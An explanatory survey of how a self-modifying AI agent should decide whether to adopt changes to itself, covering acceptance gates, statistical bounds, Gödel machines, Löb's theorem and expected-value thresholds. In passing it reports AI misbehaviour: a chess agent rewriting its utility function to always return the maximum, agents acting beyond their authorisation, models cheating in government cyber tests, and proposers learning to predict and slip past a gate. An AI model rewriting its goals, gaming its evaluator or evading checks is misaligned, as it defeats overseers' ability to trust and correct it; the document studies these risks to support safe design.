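# What evidence an agent should require before adopting changes to itself

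## The decision, the two possible errors and the terms used

A self-modifying agent is an AI system that can change parts of itself and keep running with the changes. Most current examples consist of a large language model (a program that learns from text to produce more text) and the software around it. These agents rewrite their own instructions, save notes and tools for later use, edit the code that runs them, or train on their own output. Many of these changes help, but others cause damage that nobody checked for. The agent, or whoever runs it, therefore needs a rule for deciding which changes to keep, and the hard part of writing that rule is deciding how much evidence to require.

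### The loop

The version of the agent now in use is the *incumbent*. A *proposer*, often the agent itself, produces a changed version, the *candidate*. A *gate* compares the two and decides whether the candidate replaces the incumbent. The next proposal starts from whichever version is then in use. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop, with separate software that runs and scores both versions.

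Splitting the proposer from the gate is useful because a guarantee about the gate can hold whatever the proposer does. In *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026), the proposer can be anything from a single edit to a whole run of an optimiser, and the guarantees hold as long as it has not seen the test items. According to the paper, most gates now in use are cruder and keep any revision that raises an average test score.

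A candidate can differ from the incumbent in almost any part. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separates the model, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can change, from the harness, which is the instructions, memory, tools and code around it. It also includes the environment in which the agent practises and the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, evaluates and applies changes. A corrected answer to a single task does not count as a change to the agent, even if the agent stores it, unless it alters something the agent will use again. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) divides the agent more abstractly, and lists the learning algorithm and the rule for accepting edits as separate parts that an agent might rewrite.

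An agent can also change its goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) treats every action as having two parts, what the agent does to the world and which policy or utility function (the numerical statement of its goals) it will use at the next step. In the paper's example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface that lets it type a command in place of a move and swap its utility function for one that always returns the maximum. The agent then succeeds perfectly by its new utility function and has no further reason to play chess. The paper proves that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its modifications and judges the future by its current utility function. A gate must likewise score the candidate by the incumbent's standard, because a candidate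 scored by its own standard could win by lowering that standard.

### Why adoption differs from an ordinary action

When an agent accepts a change to itself, the change affects every later task, including tasks unlike the one that prompted it, whereas an ordinary mistake affects only one task.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated personal assistant. The agent first worked through everyday requests and could update its instructions, memory or tools. The researchers then switched updating off and gave the agent, and a twin that had never updated, later tasks on which the new habits might be unsafe. One agent, for example, had written a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default. The updated agents completed 47.2% of the later tasks and the unchanged twins 35.7%. Across every version of the test tasks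 that the researchers tried, the updated agents failed the safety check in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts, against 833 for the twins. The researchers used an automated search for tasks on which the updated agent fails and its twin does not, so the gap in safety failures shows that such failures exist but is a poor guide to how often they occur in normal use.

An accepted change also shapes the proposals that come after it. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which the new version both handles later tasks and writes later modifications. Wu and colleagues point out that an operator can often restore an old version but cannot recover the resources already spent or the opportunities that a different path would have offered. The size of the effect on later proposals seems to vary. Liu and colleagues report that MetaRSI-v1,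 a system for automated AI research, gained 7.2 points in its second round with a revised improver and 4.9 with the original. For AIDE², another such system, the comparison between a discovered improver and the original was inconclusive, ending at 0.780 against 0.782.

A change may also alter the gate itself. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) calls an update "recursive" when it alters the process that forms and accepts updates, such as the verifiers. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) observes that an agent able to make such updates may choose which approval rule becomes available next, and that a choice based on limited evidence can fit chance features of that evidence. Wu and colleagues deal with the problem by assuming that the evaluator, the test data and the record of past decisions form a protected layer that no candidate can rewrite. A change to that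 layer needs a separate justification, because approval under the old rule doesn't show whether the new rule is sound.

### The two errors

A gate can make two errors. It can accept a candidate that is no better than the incumbent, which is a *false acceptance*, and also a *harmful acceptance* if the candidate is worse. It can also reject a candidate that is better. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) borrows two terms from logic, calling a gate sound if everything it accepts is an improvement and complete if it accepts every improvement. The paper proves that no program that always returns an answer can be both, once the agents it judges are expressive enough to refer to themselves. Practical gates also have only a sample of the candidate's behaviour to go on. With a fixed amount of evidence, making one error rarer makes the other more common.

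An agent can avoid all false acceptances by rejecting every proposed change. Wu and colleagues tested this in a small experiment in which a program tuned its own method for computing integrals over 40 rounds of proposals, and they repeated the run 2,000 times. With a gate that rejected every proposal, the program made no false acceptances and finished with 47.2% of its problems solved. A gate that accepted whatever looked better on eight sampled problems finished at 75.8%, but made at least one false acceptance in 76.5% of runs. A gate that used a statistical test finished at 77.7% with no false acceptances in any run, but needed about nine times as many evaluations as the eight-problem gate. When the researchers required more precise answers from the same program, the eight-problem gate also made no false acceptances, and the extra evaluations brought no benefit.

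A gate's *power* is the probability that it accepts a candidate that really is better than the incumbent. The do-nothing gate, which rejects every candidate, has zero power. It never makes the agent less safe than the incumbent, but it also rejects repairs, so any dangerous faults in the incumbent remain.

### What to settle before the test

Suppose an incumbent's true success rate on its tasks is 80% and a candidate's is 85%, though nobody running the gate can see these rates. A separate set of tasks is built to tempt the agent into unauthorised actions, meaning actions it takes without the permission it needs. The incumbent takes such an action on 1% of those tasks, which is good behaviour by current standards. *DelegationBench* (2026) cites measurements in which agents acted outside their authorisation in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested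 for cheating cheated* gives rates of 9.1% to 14.1% for four models in cyber tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The tests and definitions differ, so these figures only give a sense of scale.

Whoever runs the gate has to make several choices before anyone collects evidence on this candidate, because they could tailor later choices to the result.

The first question is what the agent would adopt. Suppose it lowers its learning rate, the size of the steps it takes in training, trains for a while and gets the 85% model. It could install that model, or it could make the lower learning rate its standard practice. Wu and colleagues argue that these are different decisions and need different evidence. For a frozen model, one observation is a fresh task that both versions attempt, and the result concerns the model's expected score on tasks of that kind. For a training procedure, one observation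 is a fresh pair of training runs, one under each procedure, and the result concerns the average over such runs. Running one trained model on a thousand tasks therefore gives a thousand observations about the model but only one about the procedure. In their demonstration with an image classifier, a model trained with a lower learning rate beat its parent by 11.9 points on 25,000 sampled comparisons. The gate was right to install the model, but the comparisons provided very little evidence about learning rates. Evidence that a procedure is better on average is also not enough to justify installing a particular model it produces, since a given run can still produce a bad one.

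A claim such as "solves 80%" may describe the particular questions in a test set or the wider population of tasks they came from. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards agency, calls these benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy, and warns that two models can differ significantly on one and not on the other. An agent that will meet new tasks usually needs the generalised figure, which has wider uncertainty. The tasks must also be new to the proposer. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* defines success by later tasks that were not used to form the change. *Certification data*, test items that only the gate uses and that the proposer never sees, serve the same purpose.

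A candidate can raise the incumbent's score from 80% to 85% by solving five more tasks in every hundred and losing none, or by solving fifteen more and losing ten that used to work. Losing a task that used to work is a *regression*. Cai and colleagues give a condition under which gains safely outweigh regressions. If the expected score on tasks the incumbent already solves may shift by 5 points on average, an 80% incumbent could lose 0.8 × 5 = 4 points overall, so improvement on the failed tasks must add more than 4 points. Regressions are common enough to matter. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that replays old sessions with each proposed change in force. Of the 383 proposals the gate rejected on replay, 211 had fixed the failure that prompted them but degraded something that had worked. Some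 of those 211 results may be due to chance, since the gate replays at most five sessions and agents' behavior varies between runs.

A gate therefore needs up to three settings besides the score. The *required gain* is the measured improvement a candidate must show. The *tolerance* is the largest loss the gate allows on any one measure. The *reference version* is the version against which the gate measures that loss, which can be the incumbent, the starting version or the best version so far.

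Finally, some measures should be limits, not terms in an average. Suppose a gate subtracts the rate of unauthorised actions from the rate of solved tasks. An incumbent that solves 80% of tasks and takes unauthorised actions on 1% of the tempting tasks scores 79. A candidate with rates of 85% and 5% scores 80, so the gate accepts it even though its rate of unauthorised actions is five times the incumbent's. Hamm and Zhang argue that gains elsewhere cannot make up for a large loss on a safety check. Their experiments show that an average can hide large losses even when safety is not involved. In one run, a single accepted edit to a prompt raised the average across six kinds of puzzle from 0.39 to 0.61, while the score on simple geometry fell from 0.29 to 0.08.

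A change unrelated to safety can still make an agent less safe. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that safety declined after models trained on their own output, even when that output contained nothing explicitly harmful. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that the rate of unsafe completions by SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer through its screen, rose from 39.5% to 55.3% on one test.

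### How to read the result

Suppose the gate runs each version on its own separately drawn set of 100 tasks. A candidate only as good as the incumbent will score five or more points higher by luck about one time in five. The candidate that truly scores 85% will come out level or behind about as often. A hundred tasks are too few to distinguish the two candidates reliably, and published comparisons are often little better. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 4 points for a model that gets half of 164 questions right, and *evalci* (2026) notes that a 2-point gap is often within the noise even on a few thousand questions. Part of the noise comes from which questions are in the test, and part from the model, which may answer the same question differently on a second try.

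A statistical gate starts from the *null hypothesis*, here the assumption that the candidate is no better, and accepts only if the results would be improbable were that true. One way to apply this is a *confidence bound*. From the results the gate computes a figure that, over many uses of the method, exceeds the true gain at most 5% of the time, and accepts if the figure is above zero. For tasks that both versions attempt, with scores between 0 and 1, Wu and colleagues give a simple version:

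lower bound = average gain − √(2 ln(1/α) / n)

Here n is the number of tasks and α is the allowed probability of false acceptance. With α = 0.05 and 100 tasks, the subtraction is 24 points, far more than a gain of 5. The bound on a measured 5-point gain rises above zero only at about 2,400 tasks. Even then, the gate would reject the 85% candidate about half the time, because its measured gain falls below 5 points as often as above. Accepting it with 80% probability requires about 7,200 tasks, according to the power formula in the same paper.

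That figure is pessimistic because the bound must hold even when the scores vary as much as possible. An ordinary large-sample test would need roughly 710 separately drawn tasks for each version. It would need fewer if both versions attempted the same tasks and the gate analysed the difference between their scores on each task, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends.

A rejection, then, is weak evidence that a candidate is bad, because it may only mean that the test was small. On the safety measure, a small test can also lead to a bad candidate being accepted. A candidate that has doubled its rate of unauthorised actions from 1% to 2% will still take at most one such action in 100 tempting tasks about 40% of the time, and the incumbent would be expected to take one. "No significant increase" is therefore a poor reason to accept. The null hypothesis for a safety limit should be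 that the candidate breaks it, and the candidate should be accepted only if the evidence rejects that hypothesis.

### The rules to compare

Statistical tests are one of several kinds of evidence an agent could require. The oldest strict rule is that of the Gödel machine, a 2003 design by Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself only after proving the rewrite worthwhile. Other rules rest on expected value, past records, or cautious use in the real world. The rules in the table can be combined, and several need to be used with others. Over many proposals, small chances of error add up. A gate can set an *error budget*, a total probability of false acceptance for the whole run, and divide it among the decisions. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) asks whether any gate can keep that total bounded while accepting useful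 changes indefinitely.

| Rule | Accept the candidate when | What the rule demands |
|---|---|---|
| Keep-if-better | its test score is higher | one set of test tasks |
| Formal proof | a proof shows that switching beats carrying on | a formal model of the agent and its surroundings, and time to search for proofs |
| Positive expected value | switching has the better average outcome, given the agent's beliefs | sound probabilities and a utility function |
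| Test on old records | the incumbent's logs support a high enough lower bound on the candidate's score | logs in which the incumbent sometimes did what the candidate would do |
| Side-by-side test | the lower bound on the gain is above zero | fresh tasks, hidden from the proposer |
| Error budget | the evidence meets a standard set by this decision's share of the budget | a record of every attempt, and usually more data as attempts mount |
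| Limits on each protected behaviour | no measure falls below the reference version by more than the tolerance | a separate score, with enough data, for each behaviour |
| Staged release | it performs acceptably on a growing share of real work | monitoring, a working way back, and harms small enough to bear at the first stage |

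## Requiring a proof that the change is safe

Any gate that relies on test scores can accept a bad change because of a lucky sample. A gate that accepts a change only on proof avoids this, because a valid proof holds for every case it covers, including untested ones. If each of a thousand accepted changes provably preserves some property, the last version still has it, and no risk of false acceptance builds up. However, someone has to state the property formally, and the agent has to find the proofs.

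### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for rewrites. The program starts with an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the outside world and may be mediocre, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. Its goal is to maximize a utility function, typically the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life.

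The searcher derives its proofs from axioms, which are statements assumed true without proof. Schmidhuber lists six kinds, which describe how the hardware changes from one step to the next, which events bring rewards or costs, how the environment may react to the machine's outputs, the rules of arithmetic and probability, the machine's starting state, and the utility function. The starting state includes the full text of the machine's own program, so the searcher can prove things about itself.

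A rewrite then goes through these steps:

1. The searcher runs many small programs called proof techniques. Each can write down a possible rewrite and build a proof line by line.
2. A technique can add a line only by copying an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording something the machine has just observed about its own state. An invalid line therefore cannot enter the proof.
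3. The technique calls a check on whether the last line is the *target theorem*, which compares two futures from a stated time t: value of running this rewrite at t > value of not running it at t.
4. If it is, and enough time remains before t, the machine waits for t to pass and then hands control to the rewrite. It has no other way to run one.

The right-hand side of the target theorem is the value of keeping the present program, which would continue searching for other rewrites. Suppose the present program solves 80% of its tasks and a candidate solves 85%, but installing the candidate would delete the searcher, which was likely to find a 95% version the next day. Over a long life, waiting is worth more, so the target theorem is false and the machine waits. If the 85% candidate keeps the searcher, the machine can adopt it and still find the better version later. Schmidhuber concludes that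 every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, in the sense that making it is worth more than waiting for any alternative the searcher might produce. The result assumes consistent axioms, and the optimum is relative to those axioms, the utility function and the initial searcher.

The machine only has to prove which value is greater, without calculating either. A proof that doubling the speed of one subroutine saves more time than the edit takes might be short. Schmidhuber also gives a weaker target theorem, with "at least as great as" instead of "greater than", under which the machine accepts any rewrite that provably makes things no worse.

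Finding the proof can take a very long time. The original searcher divides its time among proof techniques according to a probability that falls with their length. If each instruction in a technique is drawn from ten equally likely ones, a technique 20 instructions long has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, and the search is guaranteed only to take no more than about 10²⁰ times as long as running that technique alone. Schmidhuber can still call the search optimal in its order of growth because this factor stays the same as the problems get harder.

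For a language-model agent, the axioms are a greater obstacle. The machine could record that a candidate solved 85 of 100 test tasks, but to prove anything about later tasks, it would need an axiom connecting them to the tested ones. For this reason, Wu and colleagues replace the proof of each update with a statistical certificate. *Gödel Machines* acknowledges that the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or its time runs out.

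### Why an agent has trouble trusting its equal

Schmidhuber argues that a proof of the target theorem also covers all later rewrites, since the value of switching includes everything the new program later does. This makes the proof harder to find, because it has to show that the new program's later choices will be good even though they will be based on proofs that nobody has seen yet.

A result in logic, Löb's theorem, blocks the obvious way of showing this. Let S be a consistent formal system that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. The theorem states:

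If S proves "if S proves A, then A", then S proves A.

Suppose S proves "if S proves A, then A", and add to S the assumption that A is false. The enlarged system can now prove that S does not prove A, which is equivalent to proving that S and "not A" are consistent together. The enlarged system has therefore proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system of this strength can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. Adding "not A" to S therefore leads to a contradiction, so S proves A.

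Suppose an agent accepts a successor only with a proof in S that all the successor's actions will be safe. The successor also reasons in S, and takes an action only when it has proved the action safe. The agent can therefore show that S proves the safety of any action the successor takes. To conclude that the action is in fact safe, the agent needs the statement "if S proves that this action is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, S proves that statement only for actions that S can prove safe anyway. The agent would itself have to find a safety proof for each action the successor might take, so it would gain nothing by delegating.

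*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) gives a simpler case, adapted from a draft by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. A machine is allowed to perform an action once it has established a statement A, and it builds an assistant to prove theorems for it in S. The assistant reports that it has proved A, but the machine still cannot act, because it has learned only that S proves A. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows that the check will succeed.

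Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called agents that can approve successors like themselves "tiling" agents, after the way tiles repeat across a floor. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Abram Demski defines the term more generally. By his definition, a set of properties tiles if an agent and a successor that both have those properties will never modify themselves in a way that changes the properties. A safety property that tiles would survive any number of self-modifications.

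An agent also can't check its successor's actions one by one if the successor is more intelligent. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) points out that an agent able to predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The agent can therefore reason about those actions only in general terms, which the paper calls the Vingean principle. Löb's theorem blocks one of the most natural general arguments.

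### Repairs and their costs

The simplest repair is to let each agent approve only successors that reason in a weaker system than its own. Suppose T0 is the weakest system, T1 is T0 plus the assumption that whatever T0 proves is true, and each later system is built from the previous one in the same way. An agent that reasons in T10 can approve a successor that reasons in T9, which can approve one in T8. The chain ends after ten generations, and each generation can prove less than the one before.

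Another repair changes the rule for acting so that the machine with the assistant accepts "S proves A" as permission whenever it would accept A. This solves the assistant's case, but Weaver shows that it fails in others. For example, the machine might prove "either A is true or S proves A" without proving either half. A proof of either half would permit the action, but the new rule doesn't cover the combined statement.

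Weaver's own solution is to add the notion of an *assertible* statement to the system, meaning a statement that there is a perfect justification for asserting. The enlarged system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, and the machine acts on assertible statements. To keep the system consistent, Weaver drops the general principle that whatever is assertible is true. Weaver also drops the assumption that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. Weaver proves that if S is sound, meaning that its axioms are true, the system will never prove that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. The machine cannot prove within S that S is sound.

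*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* proposes that the agent believe in the soundness of S, which it must do anyway to act on its own proofs. It could then believe a proof in S from any source. This works, but the agent's approval of a successor then depends on an unproved belief as well as a proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form statements about its own beliefs, and it offers two replacements. Any such replacement must drop at least one assumption that made the standard logics attractive.

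Löb's theorem can sometimes help an agent trust its successors. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* considers a chain of agents, each of which can quit, continue or take a disastrous action. If a proof that the agents will continue safely is enough to make them do so, Löb's theorem provides that proof. But a safety argument based on this result is fragile, because the result depends on the order in which the agents examine their options. If an agent has to consider the disastrous action before it has a correct prediction about continuing, it fails to trust its successors.

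Other researchers replace proof with probability. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and improves those probabilities with more computing time. A reasoner that uses it comes to trust its own later probabilities without a proof that they are right. But the guarantees hold in the long run, so they don't determine how much evidence a particular change requires. Abram Demski is using logical induction to study when one reasoner should trust another, according to *Abram Demski*, a page from the research training programme MATS. One reasoner represents human scientific progress and the other represents progress by AI.

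Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport have also proved a tiling theorem for agents that maximise expected utility. The theorem assumes that the agent knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs, including which action its later self will judge best. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption about the later self. If the agent's error about that choice is at most ε, modifying itself can look better than leaving itself alone by at most ε. The agent would still have to learn to predict itself until ε shrank to zero, and the result doesn't show that it will.

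The problem arises because a successor will approve later changes by its own reasoning, so a simpler solution for engineers is to keep the gate fixed. If every version is checked by the same unchangeable gate, no version has to establish that the next one's judgement is sound. The drawback is that the gate never improves, and any mistake in its axioms stays. Fallenstein and Soares studied proof-based agents because they were the best formal model then available of reasoning about a successor in general terms. They did not expect real agents to base their behaviour entirely on proofs.

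### No gate accepts exactly the improvements

Even a gate that assumes its own reasoning is sound must make mistakes of one kind or the other. *The Self-Improvement Problem*, by Brian Moser and colleagues, proves this by constructing, for any gate, a candidate on which that gate fails.

In the proof, agents are programs and the score is as simple as possible. A program scores 1 if, when given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. The gate can be any program that reads the incumbent and the candidate and always stops with "accept" or "reject". The incumbent outputs 0, so it scores 0. The candidate contains a copy of the gate and works as follows:

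1. Run the gate on the incumbent and on the candidate's own code.
2. If the gate accepts, output 0. If the gate rejects, output 1.

A classical result, Kleene's recursion theorem, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate outputs 0 and scores 0, which is no better than the incumbent, so the gate has made a false acceptance. If the gate rejects the candidate, the candidate outputs 1 and scores 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement. Since the gate always either accepts or rejects, it must be wrong about this candidate. The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program scores higher than another.

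Moser and colleagues show that no search procedure can reliably find even one improvement, a task that might seem easier than judging every candidate correctly. Their proposer offers one self-referring candidate, followed by endless copies of the incumbent. If the search procedure picks the self-referring candidate, that candidate outputs 0 and is no improvement. If the procedure picks a copy or returns nothing, the candidate outputs 1, and the procedure has missed the only improvement.

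Randomness does not help. Suppose a gate flips coins as it runs, stops whatever the coins show, and gives the wrong answer with probability at most one third. Because it always stops, it has only finitely many possible runs on a given pair of programs. A program without randomness could carry out all of them, add up the exact probability of acceptance, and accept if the total is at least one half. That program would always be right, which the first proof showed to be impossible.

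Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for a proposer to construct the bad candidate, but the candidate still exists. A proposer that sees enough acceptances and rejections can learn to predict the gate's decisions. The theorem applies only to fully automatic gates, so it doesn't cover a gate that consults a person.

The theorem allows a gate to be sound, meaning that it accepts only improvements, if it may also reject some good changes. The do-nothing gate is sound. A more useful sound gate accepts a change only when a fixed, correct checker has verified a proof that the change is an improvement. Scrivens's geometric verifier can also err only by rejecting good changes, because it accepts only changes that stay within a provably safe distance of a verified version.

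A proof gate of this kind misses infinitely many improvements. Proving that a candidate scores 1 and its incumbent 0 may require proving that the incumbent runs forever. By generating all the proofs in a given formal system in turn, a program could list every pair of agents for which the system proves an improvement, but no program can list every pair for which the improvement is real. Such a program would have to list all the programs that run forever, which is impossible. Some real improvements therefore have no proof in the system. This is often acceptable for the sake of safety, except when the gate rejects a repair.

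### Limits on time and on proposals

The gate can provide both guarantees again if it judges candidates by a limited score. Suppose a candidate must answer within T steps, the proposer may offer at most B candidates, and each proposal must arrive within its own time limit. The gate can then run every candidate up to the step limit and compare it with the incumbent. It never accepts a candidate that isn't better by the limited score, and it always finds a better one if the proposer offers one. With a limit of ten minutes and 50 candidates, running them all and the incumbent on one task takes at most eight and a half hours.

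The self-referring candidate scores 0 here because it contains the gate and runs out of time before it can answer. The gate spends up to T steps on each program it examines, so a full run of the gate takes more than T steps.

The guarantee covers only the limited score, and this leaves a gap that needs no trickery by the proposer. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which each new version answers one more task quickly, stops answering two tasks slowly but correctly, and gets one more task wrong. The gate gives no credit for slow answers, so it sees only the gain. With ten tasks, the series looks like this:

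| Updates accepted | Quick and correct | Slow but correct | Wrong | Score within the time limit | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A gate that makes no errors as measured by the limited score accepts all five updates, and the agent can then solve half as many tasks as before. Retesting with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. Moser and colleagues recommend doing this from time to time, but they don't say how fast the loss could grow if the proposer adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

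### What a proof covers

A proof shows that the property it states holds if its axioms are true. The Gödel machine's target theorem is about utility, so proving it protects safety only as far as the utility function does. If that function is the rate of solved tasks minus the rate of unauthorised actions, a Gödel machine with suitable axioms could correctly prove that a more capable but less safe candidate has higher utility than the current version, and would install it. The axioms can also be consistent but false, for instance if they leave out a way users can reach the agent.

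A gate meant to protect safety therefore needs a theorem about safety. To prove that a language model takes unauthorised actions on at most 1% of tempting tasks, someone would need a formal definition of authorisation, a model of the tasks, and an analysis of all the model's weights. Narrower theorems are more practical. For example, someone could prove that the ordinary code between the model and its payment tool passes on a payment only with a valid permission. This proof holds for any weights, so the gate needs a new one only when a candidate changes the code. The proof does not cover payments by another route, permissions that a user granted by mistake, or harm that involves no payment.

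Working systems from 2026 apply proofs to objects of about this size. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) presents an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) whose own rules can change while it runs. A change takes effect only if the small trusted core of Lean, a language for writing and checking proofs, verifies a proof that existing programs will keep their results. One accepted change allowed numbers to be used as functions, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24, while (+ 1 2) still evaluates to 3. The system rejected a change that would have doubled every numeric result, because no valid proof could exist. The conditions for acceptance can change too, but only through another check one level up.

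Amin argues that such designs have become practical because proof checkers have matured and language models can now propose changes together with their proofs. The model doesn't have to be reliable, because the checker rejects bad proofs. This removes much of the search in Schmidhuber's design, but someone still has to choose what to prove. The interpreter's proof shows that the change broke nothing, but not whether adding multiplication was useful.

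A gate can use a proof to rule out damage and a measurement to establish the gain. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) does this for ordinary software. AI agents rewrite functions to make them faster, Lean checks a proof that the new function matches the old one, and the system times the result. Several rules guard against valid proofs about the wrong thing. The original function must stay byte-for-byte identical, the agent may not redefine what "equal" means, and the code that runs must be the code that the proof describes. The method excludes functions whose behaviour depends on input and output or on calls to outside code. This rules out an agent's messages, purchases and file deletions, which are the actions that most need a guarantee.

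An agent can write verified proofs without proving anything about its changes to itself. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), an agent rewrites its own workflow, tools and code to prove more theorems. Lean checks the proofs inside a runtime that the agent cannot alter, so the agent cannot raise its score by claiming successes it did not have. But no proof shows that a rewritten agent is better than its parent. The evidence for that is the number of theorems each version proves, and a version that proves more on one set of problems may still do worse on the next.

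## Adopting when expected value is positive

An agent that cannot prove a change is an improvement can still judge that it is worth adopting. A gate based on *expected value* weights each possible outcome by its probability and accepts the candidate if the average outcome is better than keeping the incumbent. How confident the agent must be therefore depends on how much the change could gain or lose.

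### The threshold

Let p be the probability that the candidate is better than the incumbent. If it is better, adopting it gains G, and if it is not, adopting it loses L. Adoption is worthwhile on average when

pG > (1 − p)L, or equivalently p > L / (L + G)

If the possible gain and loss are equal, p, the probability that the change helps, must exceed 50%. A new format for the agent's notes might gain ten times what it could lose, since the agent can easily switch back, so p only needs to exceed about 9%. For a change to the code that handles payments, the loss might be 99 times the gain, so p must exceed 99%. Requiring 95% certainty for both changes would be too strict for the notes and too lax for the payment code.

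This p differs from the confidence level of a statistical test. Suppose one proposal in ten is a real improvement, and a test accepts 80% of the improvements and 5% of the rest. Out of 100 proposals, it accepts on average 8 improvements and 4.5 others, so an accepted candidate is an improvement with probability 0.64. That probability is high enough for the notes but far too low for the payments.

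The strongest case for relying on this rule alone is in Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, where the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that the value of creating a new version of an agent is one more quantity to estimate. If the agent estimates as well as people do and shares their values, it will not predictably overrate or underrate the new version. It will therefore already take as much care as people would want, and an extra threshold would only make it refuse changes that they would approve.

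The argument holds only if the agent's probabilities are calibrated and its values match the users'. An agent is *calibrated* if events it gives a 90% probability happen 90% of the time. Suppose an overconfident agent puts p at 0.995 for the payment change when the true figure is 0.95. It expects to gain 0.5G but loses 4G on average. Such errors are hard to detect from a track record. An agent that claims 99% and is right 97% of the time has about a one in five chance of failing at most once in 100 adoptions. Differing values can also lead an agent to adopt changes the users would reject. If the users think the loss is 99 times the gain and the agent thinks it is four times, the agent will adopt a change when p is just above 0.8, while the users would require p to be above 0.99.

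### Many good bets in a row

Suppose an agent adopts twenty changes with independent outcomes, each with p at exactly 0.99 and a possible loss of 99G. The probability that all twenty are good is 0.99²⁰, or 82%, so the chance of at least one bad change is 18%. After a hundred such changes, it is 63%.

When a change has a 0.99 probability of being good, the agent breaks even on average by adopting it. At 0.995, each adoption gains 0.5G on average, so twenty gain 10G, but there is a 9.5% chance that at least one of the twenty changes is bad. The rule is working as intended, because it maximises the average result and doesn't limit the chance that something goes wrong during the run. An operator who wants such a limit also needs an error budget.

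A defender of the rule could reply that if one bad change would be terrible, L was set too low. This is partly right. If a bad change would end the run, for example, L should include all the later gains the agent would forfeit. But with any finite L, an agent following the rule will keep accepting small risks as long as each change has positive expected value. A thousand changes, each with a 0.999 probability of being good, have the same 63% chance of including a bad one.

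Christiano answers that there need not be many changes. Ten improvements of 30% each multiply an agent's efficiency by more than 13, so the number of important decisions may be in the tens. Saving up small changes until they add up to a 30% gain slows progress by less than a quarter. Related changes also tend to fail together, so at least one failure is less likely than it would be if the changes were independent. However, a batch that tests well as a whole can include a harmful change whose effect the others hide.

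### Paying for evidence, and waiting

The agent often has a third option, which is to test further. Take the payment change with p = 0.98, just under the threshold. Adopting it would lose 1.0G on average, so without more evidence the agent should reject it. Suppose a test passes every good candidate and catches nine out of ten bad ones. An agent that adopts only after a pass can expect

0.98 × G − 0.002 × 99G = 0.78G

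The agent should therefore run the test if it uses resources worth less than 0.78G. A second, equally accurate test whose mistakes are independent of the first's would raise the expected value to 0.96G, and a third would raise it to 0.98G. If each test uses resources worth 0.1G, the agent should run only two. If the tests tend to miss the same flaws, the second adds less value.

Evidence has value only if it could change the decision. Suppose the new format for notes has an even chance of helping, and the agent loses 0.1G if it adopts the format and it doesn't help. A perfect test would prevent that loss half the time, so testing is worth at most 0.05G on average. If the test uses resources worth 0.1G, the agent should skip it and adopt the format.

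For a change that the agent cannot undo, L/(L + G) is too low a threshold. It compares adopting now with never adopting, when the real alternative is usually to wait. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine avoids this mistake by comparing each rewrite with continuing the search. Suppose p is 0.995, so that adopting the payment change now is worth 0.5G. Waiting for the test described above costs 5% of the gain through delay, but it removes nine-tenths of the risk:

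0.95 × 0.995 × G − 0.0005 × 99G = 0.90G

Waiting is better, even though the candidate has passed the threshold. Adopting at once would be better only if p were above about 0.9994. Waiting lets the agent refuse the change if the test goes badly, whereas adopting it now would be permanent.

If the agent can undo the change, L is only the harm done before someone notices it and reverses the change. If reversal cuts the loss from 99G to 9G, the threshold falls from 0.99 to 0.9, and the agent can learn from using the new version. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) points out that an agent cannot learn this way about changes that alter it permanently, because it never sees all the consequences. When the current version is the dangerous one, any harm it does while the agent waits counts against waiting.

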